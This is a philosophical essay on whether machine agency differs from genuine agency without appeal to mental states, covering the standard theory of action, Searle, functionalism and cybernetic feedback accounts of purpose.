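# Can artificial agents be distinguished from genuine agents without attributing mental states?

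## What is being asked when a machine's agency is called artificial?

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. People are the standard example, and most writers add at least some animals. Computer scientists also use "agent" for machines and programs. List notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a textbook of artificial intelligence, describe their field as the study of agents that take in information from their surroundings and perform actions.

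*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on an IVADO symposium for philosophers and AI researchers, describes how the two groups use the word "agent" differently. AI researchers often use it without implying any subjectivity or moral responsibility, while philosophers typically think of agents as members of a moral and political community. Public discussion switches between the two uses and adopts words such as "decision", "choice" and "intention". Many philosophers conclude that machines are agents in name only. They then need to explain what machines lack. The most obvious answer is minds, but philosophers disagree about what a mind is and which systems have one. This raises the question of whether the difference between artificial and genuine agents can rest on something else.

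### Acting and being acted on

When a fire burns a log, the fire is active and the log is passive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* starts from this contrast and adds two finer ones. The first is between fire and animals, since ants building a nest or a cat hunting a bird do something that no fire does. The second is between what these animals do and what people do when they join a protest or knit a sweater, which a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle regards as an exercise of reason.

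A machine is active in the way that the fire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* observes that in a very broad sense agency is almost everywhere, since all things that enter into causal relations act on one another. Chemists use this sense when they speak of a bleaching agent. In the dispute about machines, agency has a narrower sense, and the question is whether a given machine belongs with the fire or with the ants. Whether it could also do what the protester does is a separate question, since a machine that could not might still belong with the ants.

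Grammar does little to separate what a person does from what merely happens to that person. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action points out that the verb "to do" also covers coughing, sneezing and blinking. When a person raises an arm, the arm goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what more there is to raising it. If somebody tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm goes up, nobody has raised it. Philosophers have mostly answered Wittgenstein's question with something mental, such as a desire, an act of will or, in the standard theory of action, a set of mental states that cause the movement in the right way.

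A robot arm on an assembly line also goes up. The usual explanation of what is missing in that case relies on terms whose application to machines is in dispute. Another problem with this explanation, which Pacherie (2026) identifies in *Agency*, is that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency.

### Two senses of "artificial"

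The word "artificial" can describe either an imitation or a real thing that people produce, as the philosopher Robert Sokolowski explained in 1988. Artificial flowers are paper, and a person who takes them for flowers is mistaken, but artificial light does light up a room. One object can have features that are artificial in each sense. The imitation wood inside a car looks like wood from some angles but burns like plastic, while the car's motion is real, even though the car moves only because people built it to.

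Artificial light is real light, but paper flowers only imitate flowers. If artificial agents are like artificial light, they are genuine agents that were made, and we can tell them apart from other agents by their origin alone. If they are like paper flowers, they lack something that genuine agents have, and we need to say what it is. To avoid prejudging the question, we can use "artificial agent" for a made system that people call an agent and "genuine agent" for a system that really acts, whatever its origin, so that a single system could be both.

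The verdict may also vary from one capacity to another, as it does for the car, so a machine may have one capacity and only appear to have another. According to List, the philosopher Luciano Floridi regards current AI systems as a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran suggested nearly the reverse, that contemporary AI may be intelligence without agency.

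Sokolowski also explained why inspection does not settle such disagreements. Anyone can see that a lamp illuminates and that an aeroplane flies, but thinking is harder to see. A person who knows a machine only through a screen may be like someone who has seen the imitation wood from only one side. Acting raises the same difficulty if it involves anything beyond visible movement.

### What counts as a mental state

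Whether an account attributes mental states to a machine depends on what "mental state" means, and writers use the term in at least three ways.

Some people think genuine agency requires experience, such as what it is like to feel pain or taste coffee. Patricia Gautrin, an AI ethicist at the symposium, illustrated this sense with the philosophical zombie that David Chalmers made famous, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. If agency requires experience, the zombie is not an agent, and even a highly sophisticated machine may not be one. The AI researcher Tegan Maharaj argued instead that the forms of agency that matter for safety and governance do not require consciousness. She added that consciousness, unlike agency, has no widely accepted computational equivalent.

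Other writers have in mind states with content, meaning states that are about something, such as a belief that there is milk in the fridge or a desire for milk. List uses such states to define intentional agency, the capacity to act toward goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein likewise take the title question to be about beliefs, desires and intentions, and they approach it through internal representations and dispositions to act. Such an inquiry can leave experience aside. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has introduced a modified concept, "belief\*", to avoid questions about consciousness.

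It is not always clear which states have content. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that an animal's behaviour can sometimes be explained as well by drives as by desires, and drives are more basic mechanisms that need not represent anything. Meaningful output does not show that a system has states with content either. A neon sign that reads "Hotel" means something, but no one thinks the sign has beliefs about hotels. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that even if a chatbot's sentences refer to things in the world, as one theory of linguistic function implies, it would not follow that the chatbot refers to those things intentionally or has any mental properties.

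Finally, people often talk as if a system had mental states without meaning it literally. Someone who says that the thermostat thinks the room is cold is usually just describing a switch. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, makes this way of talking more precise by describing language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having the corresponding belief. This definition leaves open whether the system also has the belief, so the claim that machines have only quasi-beliefs needs a separate argument.

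### Descartes and the soul

Earlier writers put the question in terms of the soul, and René Descartes' *Discourse on the Method* (1637) shows why. In its fifth part, he argued that mechanics could explain nearly everything a living body does. In his account, heat from the heart drives the blood, the finest particles of the blood pass through the nerves into the muscles, and the limbs can move without any direction from the will. He concluded that an animal's body was a machine, though one made by God and far better arranged than anything a human could build. He thought that if a machine had the organs and outward shape of a monkey, nobody could tell that it differed in nature from a monkey.

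Descartes proposed two tests that he thought would distinguish a machine in human shape from a human being. The first is whether it can hold a conversation. A machine might utter words, and might even cry out that it is hurt when someone touches it in a certain place, but it could not vary its words to respond to the meaning of whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. The second is whether it can act well across a wide range of situations. A machine may do some things better than people, as a clock keeps better time, but it will fail at others because its parts need a particular arrangement for each action. Descartes called reason, by contrast, "a universal instrument". He considered it impossible for practical purposes that any machine could contain enough separate arrangements to cope with every situation in life.

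Both tests concern performance that anyone can observe. The soul comes in at the next step, where Descartes argues that reason cannot arise from the powers of matter and that God must have created the rational soul separately. He used it to explain what he believed no mechanism could do. Animals fell on the same side as clocks, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot converse. (Aristotle, by contrast, had ascribed a soul of some kind to every living thing.)

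Machines now do much of what Descartes thought they never would. Chatbots hold complex conversations on many subjects, and the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel told the IVADO symposium that in many contexts people struggle to tell language models from humans. It is more plausible that Descartes underestimated what an arrangement of parts can do than that these machines have rational souls, as a strict follower of his would have to conclude. If he did, passing his tests is no evidence of a soul. People who still want to distinguish machines from genuine agents tend to appeal to minds or consciousness where Descartes appealed to the soul, and like him, they must explain what these add to the behavior.

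### A weak and a strong requirement

An answer can avoid attributing mental states in a weak or a strong sense. It meets the weak requirement if it states the difference between artificial and genuine agents without ascribing a mind to the artificial ones, and the strong requirement if it does so without using mental terms for either kind.

The statement "people have minds and machines do not" meets the weak requirement because it denies minds to machines, but it fails the strong one because it ascribes minds to people and bases the whole distinction on that. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi defended a position of this form at the symposium, arguing that large language models are not agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

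She may be right, but her position depends on being able to tell which systems have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency describes the nature of representational mental states as one of the most controversial questions in the philosophy of mind. Her position could also draw the line in the wrong place. If some simple organisms act without having minds, lacking a mind cannot be what disqualifies a machine. These are the main reasons to want an answer that meets the strong requirement.

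However, a satisfactory answer must also identify a difference that bears on acting, not just leave out mental terms. "Machines come from factories and people do not" contains no mental terms, but it gives no reason to think that machines do not act. It identifies only a difference in origin, like the difference between lamplight and daylight, which are both light.

How demanding the strong requirement is also depends on what counts as "mental". An account that says every agent has an internal representation of its goal would meet the requirement if only experiences count as mental, but not if all states with content do. An account can describe a system as if it had beliefs and still meet the requirement, provided that the account works without that language.

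### Five test cases

Five systems are useful for checking any proposed answer. A river changes its surroundings greatly by cutting valleys and carrying away bridges, but hardly anyone believes that it acts in the narrower sense, so a definition that admits the river is too wide. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep it near a setting. Unlike the river, it corrects departures from a target, though a person chose the target.

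A bacterium swimming towards food has no brain and no designer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues count even bacteria as minimal agents, without supposing that bacteria represent their goals. Anyone whose account of agency excludes the bacterium has to explain why it only appears to act.

A game-playing program that learns from reward makes moves, receives a score and adjusts its own settings so that moves which led to higher scores become more likely. After enough games, it may play in ways no programmer wrote down. The cognitive scientist Clémence Bergerot, who works on this training method (reinforcement learning), told the symposium that it produces some aspects of agency in rudimentary form. She also stressed its limits, since designers specify the goal and the architecture fixes the boundary between the system and its environment.

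The most complicated case is the language-model agent. A language model is a network, trained on a very large amount of writing, that takes a text and produces a likely continuation. By itself it outputs only text. To turn it into an agent, developers place it inside an ordinary program that runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task, a description of the available tools (such as web search or a way to run code) and a record of what has happened so far. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. This continues until the output marks the task as complete or the program reaches a limit. If the task is to repair faulty software, successive outputs may contain requests to open a file, change a line, run a test and, after the test fails, change the line again.

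*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that such agents add memory, tools, action and the handling of several kinds of input. It cautions that there is little evidence so far on how these additions affect questions about understanding or consciousness, and that people can attribute too few mental states to such systems as well as too many. Developers commonly say that the agent "plans" a repair, "notices" the failed test and "decides" to try again. This loop can be described without those verbs, but that alone does not show that what the developers say is false.

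It is also unclear which thing would be the agent. The same network can serve many users at once, and the surrounding program may be simple. Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are dealing with a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a particular conversation, rather than with the abstract model or a piece of hardware.

### The families of answer

According to the standard theory, an agent is a system whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its movements in the right way. Behavioural accounts define agency by what a system does, and Floridi and J. W. Sanders's version allows for moral agents that have no mental states. For Daniel Dennett, a system is an intentional agent if observers can make useful and extensive predictions by treating it as one. Accounts of learned function hold that a history of selection or learning can give a system's states a purpose,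 and perhaps give the system goals of its own. For Barandiaran, genuine agents actively maintain themselves, so some outcomes matter for them. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre emphasises where goals come from, since AI agents pursue ends that people have assigned to them. Some doubt that there is a single dividing line. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, for example, distinguishes minimal, intentional and rational agency, and would ask which of these each machine has.

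## Does acting require beliefs, desires and intentions?

In the philosophy of action, agency usually means the capacity to act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this usage in Aristotle and Hume and traces its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). If Anscombe and Davidson were right about what acting is, a machine acts only if it can do things intentionally, which, on the usual view, requires beliefs, desires and intentions.

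### The standard conception

Anscombe and Davidson shared what philosophers now call the standard conception of action, which explains action in terms of intentional action. In their view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose you turn on a light at home and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. You did not alert him on purpose, but alerting him was still your action, because the same event was also your turning on the light, which you did on purpose. If a sneeze had alerted him instead, the event would not have been intentional under any description, so it would have been something that happened to you.

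The standard conception also links acting intentionally with acting for a reason. Anscombe and Davidson adopted Aristotle's idea of a practical syllogism, in which one premise gives a goal (having light to read by) and the other gives a way to reach it (pressing the switch). Davidson originally thought that having an intention was just having the matching desire and belief. Most philosophers of action now treat intention as a distinct kind of state, and Michael Bratman's work on planning is one of the main reasons. A person can want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it at work, but someone who intends to go to the beach has settled the matter and can start arranging a lift.

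People often have a reason for an action that plays no part in why they do it. A man who wants to avoid his sister's phone call and needs milk may leave the house only for the milk. On Davidson's account, the need for milk is the reason he left because it caused him to leave. This idea is the basis of the standard theory of action, which holds that an event is an intentional action if the agent's mental states make it reasonable from the agent's point of view and cause it in the right way. A being counts as an agent if its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause suitable movements in that way.

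### Davidson's climber

The theory needs the words "in the right way" because of a case Davidson described in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight and the danger by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental state caused the movement he intended, and the movement made sense given what he wanted, but he lost his grip rather than let go, much as a sleeper's arm goes up when somebody tickles him. A mental cause is therefore not sufficient for action, even when it fits the result.

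Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. In another, from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he accidentally kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew is driving on purpose, although the outcome matches his plan by coincidence. The climber's case is more troubling for a theory of action because he doesn't act at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deviant chains as the most serious and persistent problem for the standard theory. A common response is that the intention must guide the movement as it unfolds, so that a slightly different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The climber's intention does not guide his movement this way, because his nervousness would have loosened his hands whichever finger he meant to lift first. Davidson himself doubted that anyone could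 completely spell out the right way for mental states to cause an action.

The same thing can go wrong in a machine. Suppose a language-model agent's record contains a plan to delete a temporary folder, and the plan is so long that it crashes the surrounding program, which erases the folder as it fails. The plan caused the result it described, but the agent did not carry out the plan. We can see this without deciding whether the plan was a mental state. Guidance of the right kind is therefore separate from having a mind, and an account of agency could require only the guidance.

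### Applying the theory to machines

The standard theory requires an agent to have states with content and to be able to combine them as premises in working out what to do. A river has no such states. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating, which is roughly the causal structure the theory describes, but it cannot combine that state with others to reach a decision. A game-playing program comes closer if it estimates the value of several possible moves and compares them.

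The language-model agent's record may even contain a written version of the practical syllogism, with a goal (make the test pass), a claim about means (changing line 12 will fix the error) and then a request to change line 12. The dispute is whether anything in the system is a belief or a desire, or whether the record only contains the kind of sentences that someone with beliefs and desires would write.

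Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. Dogs fail this condition, although most people would say that dogs act, and a language-model agent meets it, at least on the surface. Philosophers who want to include dogs and exclude the machine need some other account of what makes a state a belief.

### Searle's distinction

John Searle discussed intentionality, the philosophers' term for being about something, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A belief about Paris and a fear of spiders both have intentionality. Despite its name, it has no special connection with doing things on purpose.

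Searle distinguished three ways in which people talk about intentionality. A thirsty person has a desire for water, and the desire is about water regardless of how anyone else interprets it. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When a gardener says that the lawn is thirsty, the lawn has only "as-if" intentionality, which Searle did not regard as intentionality at all, since the lawn does not want anything.

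He added that nearly anything can behave as if it had a mind. We could say that water running downhill tries to reach the bottom and cleverly looks for the easiest route. If that were enough for having a mind, everything would have one.

The distinction suggests that the plan in the language-model agent's record is about line 12 in the way that a shopping list is about milk. The list can guide a shopper around the store although it has no desire for milk. Keshet (2026) similarly argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the apparent intentionality of language models is derived, and that probabilistic input-output mappings learned from data fully characterise how the models operate.

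### Arguments that machines lack the required states

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), compared computers with five conditions from contemporary action theory: an agent has internal mental states, including an "intending to act"; there is an outward movement; the mental states cause the movement; the movement has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Johnson thought that computers plausibly meet every condition except the one about having mental states. For example, a change inside a computer can send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But she argued that computers have no mental states, and that even if we called some of their states mental, they would have no intendings that arise from freedom.

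To show what an intending adds, Johnson imagined two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Both believe she is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun. John shoots her and Jack does not. Johnson attributed the difference to John's freedom, which she admitted was somewhat mysterious. Defenders of the standard theory could instead say that John's desire was stronger, or that Jack cared more about something else. If the two men really were alike in these respects, saying that John acted freely would not explain the difference.

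Johnson also considered the reply that some computers are non-deterministic and so might be free too. She answered that we cannot know whether their indeterminacy resembles ours in the way that matters morally. Not knowing this is a good reason to doubt that computers can be independent moral agents, but it does not support her conclusion that they never can be.

Johnson also argued that people contribute to what a device does. A landmine that kills a child many years after a war explodes without anyone's help, but people designed it and soldiers put it there. Johnson held that the explosion results from designer, user and device together. She said the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns more efficient methods as it goes. People do share responsibility for what such a program does, but that doesn't show that the program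 contributes no action of its own, since a soldier who carries out someone else's plan still acts.

Johnson treated action as behaviour that arises from moral agency. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, separates action from moral agency. In his view, dogs act even though they cannot deliberate about reasons, but a tree does not act when it grows leaves. A computer would be an artificial agent if it satisfied the criteria for agency. Moral agency also requires the ability to choose freely and to know right from wrong, and Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that these abilities presuppose consciousness. He argues that praise and blame make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. This argument concerns whether we can hold machines accountable, and a machine could fail his test for moral agency and still act.

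According to Facal's summary of her talk, Hattiangadi described large language models as sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data. She argued that people naturally interpret behaviour in terms of intentions, but that a system can behave like an agent without the capacities that make agency possible. She also questioned the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system would automatically be an agent.

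Her warning about resemblance is sound, since a recording of a conversation also resembles one. The statistical description is weaker evidence. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, cites an error that Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers that hit strings, but it doesn't follow that it cannot produce harmony. Similarly, a language model may predict words by using states that work as beliefs. Semler still reaches the same verdict as Hattiangadi about the AI systems that existed in January 2025, arguing that they lacked mental states under both theories of mind the thesis considers. Unlike Himma, Semler argues that even moral agency does not require experience.

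### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state entirely by its functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. The belief that it is raining is, roughly, a state that the sight of rain tends to produce and that, together with a desire to stay dry, tends to make a person take an umbrella. This definition doesn't require neurons, so beliefs could in principle run on silicon, just as clocks can run on springs, quartz crystals or falling water.

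O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, similarly describes the main function of a desire as representing a way things could be and motivating behaviour that would make them so. The function of a belief is to represent how things are.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, designed a small artificial system to fit Davidson's view of action. It cannot observe the state of its surroundings directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities when it makes an observation. The updated probabilities play the role of beliefs. Another set of probabilities states how strongly the system favours each observation, and these preferences play the role of desires. To choose a plan, the system calculates a quantity called expected free energy, which in its usual form is

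−E[ln P(o)] − I

Here P(o) measures how strongly the system prefers an observation o, E is the average over the observations it expects if it follows the plan, and I is how much it expects to learn about the hidden state by following the plan. The system selects the plan with the lowest total, so it favours plans that are likely to lead to preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty.

Wilson and colleagues give the example of a simplified T-shaped maze in which the system takes two steps. It can go left, right or down to a cue, and its possible observations include cheese and a shock. If it does not know which side has the cheese, visiting the cue can be the best first step, even though there is no cheese there, because what it learns determines where it should go next. Anyone who inspects the system can trace each step to the probabilities and preferences that led to it. Wilson and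 colleagues regard this as a computational version of Davidson's requirement that mental states cause and explain actions.

If having the right roles is enough, this system has beliefs and desires. But it is so simple that many people will take it as a sign that the roles are too easy to fill. Functionalists can respond by adding requirements. O'Brien suggests that an intentional agent must be able to cope with obstacles flexibly, revise its information rationally and have some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose. A language-model agent that tries another repair after reading the result of a failed test shows some flexibility. But if it affirms a claim under one wording of a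 question and denies it under another, it is hard to say what it believes.

Fewer machines fill the roles of belief and desire when functionalists define those roles more richly, but functionalism does not restrict any role to living things. A machine that filled all of them would have beliefs and desires in the same sense as a person. It would then be a genuine agent, though made by people, and its agency would not differ in kind from ours.

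O'Brien raises a further doubt with an imaginary computer. In a certain state, it has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire-like state that its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on it. Its designer therefore does not directly determine what it does. Even so, O'Brien finds it unclear whether the computer controls its behaviour or is only a place where causes produce effects. Critics of the standard theory make the same complaint about its account of human beings, asking where the agent is if mental events cause bodily movements. Alfred Mele replies that the agent is the human being who acts. Anyone who accepts that reply for people needs a reason not to accept a similar one for computers.

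It is also hard to tell whether a real machine fills the roles. Goldstein and Levinstein survey four kinds of theory about what makes a state represent something: informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic. Teleosemantic theories appeal to the state's function; Fred Dretske, for example, emphasised a history of learning. Researchers who look inside a network therefore have no agreed standard for what counts as a representation. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that current methods for matching parts of a language model to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour.

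*Do others mind?* goes further and rejects the requirement of internal mental states for moral agency, since we cannot observe other people's mental states either. But moral agency could still require mental states even if they are hard to detect, just as people had infections long before doctors could detect most of them.

### Searle's answer to functionalism

Searle denied that a state is a belief because it fills a certain role, at least if a program can fill that role. In a 1980 thought experiment, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters that are good answers to the questions, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program also handles symbols according to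 their form, so it gains no more understanding from running the program than the man does from following the rules.

Some functionalists responded that the man is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he contained the entire system, and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and moving limbs, but Searle argued that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

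These replies are less decisive than they look. A man who memorised enough rules to converse in Chinese would have an enormous structure in his head that nobody has ever had, and we may not be able to infer what that structure does from his own failure to understand. Our sense that nothing in the room understands comes partly from picturing a man with a book, but the rules would have to be vastly more complicated than any book we know.

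Searle considered the brain a kind of machine, and he accepted that an artefact with the same causal powers could think. He denied only that running a program was sufficient for thinking. So for him the important difference was between systems that have these powers and systems that merely simulate them, whatever their origin. He left it to scientists to discover what the powers are, and until they do, we can't use his view to tell whether a new machine has them.

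### Acting without representing anything

Searle and the functionalists disagree about what a belief is, but some philosophers doubt that acting always requires beliefs. Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, emphasised skilled coping, the smooth and often effortless way people respond to situations they know how to handle. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, and a jazz musician answers another player's phrase before having time to deliberate.

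Critics of the standard theory argue that it handles such cases badly. It implies that the driver has a huge number of very specific beliefs and desires about pedals and distances, and there is no generally accepted theory of what such representations are. The critics think that the driver's dispositions and the features of the road explain the behaviour well enough.

Defenders answer that beliefs and intentions do not have to be conscious, and that automatic motor routines can handle the details. They add that the driver may not intend each gear change, but she usually intends to get somewhere, and the gear changes serve that purpose. This is a good answer for most human skills, but it does not help with a creature that has no larger plans for its habits to serve.

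O'Brien imagines a bee that senses nectar and keeps trying to fly towards it despite plenty of evidence that something is in the way. Information about the nectar triggers the flight directly, without any desire. O'Brien doubts that such a bee is an intentional agent. A cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog and retreats to wait for a better moment is a plausible one, even if it never thinks of the dog as a reason to retreat. But the bee could still act without being an *intentional* agent, and so could the bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues count as a minimal agent.

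If they are right, the standard theory is too narrow to cover all agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* recommend reading it more modestly, as explaining intentional agency, which is one central kind. On this reading, a bacterium can act without beliefs, and perhaps a machine can too.

More radical writers hold that no agency, including ours, requires representations. Planning is the main obstacle to this view. Someone who saves for years to buy a house responds to something that does not exist yet, and nothing around her now can guide her as the road guides a driver. People also reason about abstract ideas and about what would have happened if they had acted differently. All of this is difficult to explain without states that represent absent things. But this supports the standard theory only for agents that plan, and gives no reason to think that a bacterium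 needs representations to act.

A language-model agent produces and follows plans with many steps, which in people seems to require representation, but it may lack whatever makes a bacterium an agent. In living things, we can think of intentional agency as added to a more basic kind, but we cannot assume that machines developed in the same order. Evidence that a machine represents its goals therefore does not show that it also has the more basic kind of agency.

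If we drop the mental requirement because of these difficulties, we need something to replace it. *Agents and their actions* argues that some human actions are not intentional under any description, that agency involves an agent's causing an event, and that there are inanimate agents. In that broad sense, a river is an agent when it carries away a bridge. Without a replacement for the mental requirement, we lose the narrower sense of agency at issue in the dispute about machines.

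### Which requirement the account can meet

Johnson and Hattiangadi meet the weak requirement by denying that machines have minds, but not the strong one, because they need mental terms to say what machines lack. The same is true of Searle's version, since the causal powers that matter to him are powers to produce a mind.

A functionalist could try to avoid mental vocabulary by replacing beliefs and desires with states that track the surroundings and states that drive the system to change them, and describing how the two combine to guide movement. But if states with content count as mental, the new terms describe the same mental states. If they don't, the theory meets the strong requirement but no longer separates machines as such from genuine agents, because any machine with the right organisation is a genuine agent.

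## Can agency be defined by what a system does?

Some writers avoid the dispute over beliefs and desires by defining agency by what a system does. Observers can record a system's inputs and outputs, and how they are related, whatever goes on inside it. In the 1940s, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer used such relations to define purpose, which philosophers usually tie to desires and intentions.

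### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classified behaviour without referring to the internal structure of the thing that behaves. They defined behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that is detectable from outside. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because moving air carries the bird.

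Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They conceded that this was vague but thought voluntary movement showed the concept to be sound. A person who drinks from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. The researchers considered the purpose of such an act a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation.

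They denied that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to be random. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it fires just as well at nothing. A torpedo that seeks its target is different, because signals from the target control its course. Engineers call this negative feedback: the difference between where the system is and where it would be at the goal determines what it does next. In the simplest case we can write

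dx/dt = −k(x − g)

Here x is the current state, g is the goal, and the positive number k sets the strength of the correction. The state falls when it is above the goal and rises when it is below.

Machines and people can go wrong in the same way when they correct their movements. A machine that chases a moving light may swing too far, receive a stronger signal from the other side and swing back even further, until it misses the light altogether. When patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function was to control feedback in purposeful movement.

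They concluded that machines and organisms show the same broad classes of behaviour, although their materials and construction are very different. They ranked systems that use feedback by how well those systems predict. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone. They thought that humans might differ from other mammals partly because humans are capable of higher orders of prediction. That would be a difference of degree, and machines could also be capable of such prediction.

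Feedback devices are older than the feedback account of purpose. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1624 report about a furnace by Cornelis Drebbel that kept its fire at any heat the user wanted. Thirteen years later, Descartes compared animals to clocks in the *Discourse*. On the feedback account, a thermostat would have been a better comparison, because clocks have no purpose.

### Taylor's objections

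The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every part of this account. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he argued that a motionless object would show "behavior" as the three men defined it if other things moved around it. He is right, since a boulder in a stream changes its position relative to the water. But this objection affects only their widest category, behavior. The boulder supplies no energy and corrects no error, so their account doesn't require anyone to call it purposeful.

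Taylor also imagined a torpedo that a ship pulls by a rope. The torpedo eventually reaches the ship, and the rope brings it back on course when a wave knocks it aside. Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that this torpedo is passive because its energy comes from the ship. Taylor could give it its own engine and use the rope only for steering, but the rope would then act as a guidance signal, and the example would no longer be absurd.

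A cup of coffee presents a similar difficulty. It cools according to the equation above, with g as the temperature of the room, although no one thinks it is trying to reach room temperature. The coffee differs from a thermostat in how it responds to disturbances. If someone opens a window in winter, the coffee settles at the new, lower temperature of the room, whereas the thermostat switches on the heating to restore the old one. An observer can discover this difference from the outside, but only by checking how each responds to changes, not from a record of a single undisturbed run.

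Taylor's more serious complaint was that we cannot pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If a thermostat's sensor is next to a lamp, the thermostat will leave the room cold, because it controls the temperature of the sensor. The warm room is our goal, which we attribute to the thermostat. A defender of the feedback account can accept this and say that the thermostat's goal is the state its corrections preserve, whatever its owner wanted. This makes the goal objective, but rather different from the one people usually attribute to the device.

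Israel Scheffler raised a related problem in 1959. A cat may wait beside a mousehole although there is no mouse in it. No signal from a mouse can be guiding the cat, so on the 1943 account it is hard to say what the cat's goal is. A thermostat can likewise run the heating for hours in a room too draughty ever to reach the set temperature. A setting inside the device fixes its goal. We can treat the cat in the same way if something in its brain plays the role of the setting. But then we are describing more than behaviour, and some philosophers would call that inner state a desire.

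In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. They described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

The driver might give up the chase and wait at the man's house, but this is another difference in behaviour, and engineers could build a car that did the same. Taylor replied that purposes involve desires and beliefs. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. His account is therefore close to what became the standard theory and has the same difficulty with bacteria.

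### Definitions from computer science

When computer scientists began to call their programs agents, they had to decide which programs deserved the name. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected about a dozen definitions and found no general agreement. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig defined an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because its thermometer serves as a sensor and its switch as an effector.

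Franklin and Graesser observed that Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. This is consistent with Russell and Norvig's purpose, since they meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. But we cannot use a definition with that aim to decide whether machines are genuine agents.

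Franklin and Graesser proposed a narrower definition. An autonomous agent, in their sense, is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because the payments it calculates do not normally change its later input, and because it stops after each run until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that monitored a person's typing and corrected mistakes as they appeared might qualify.

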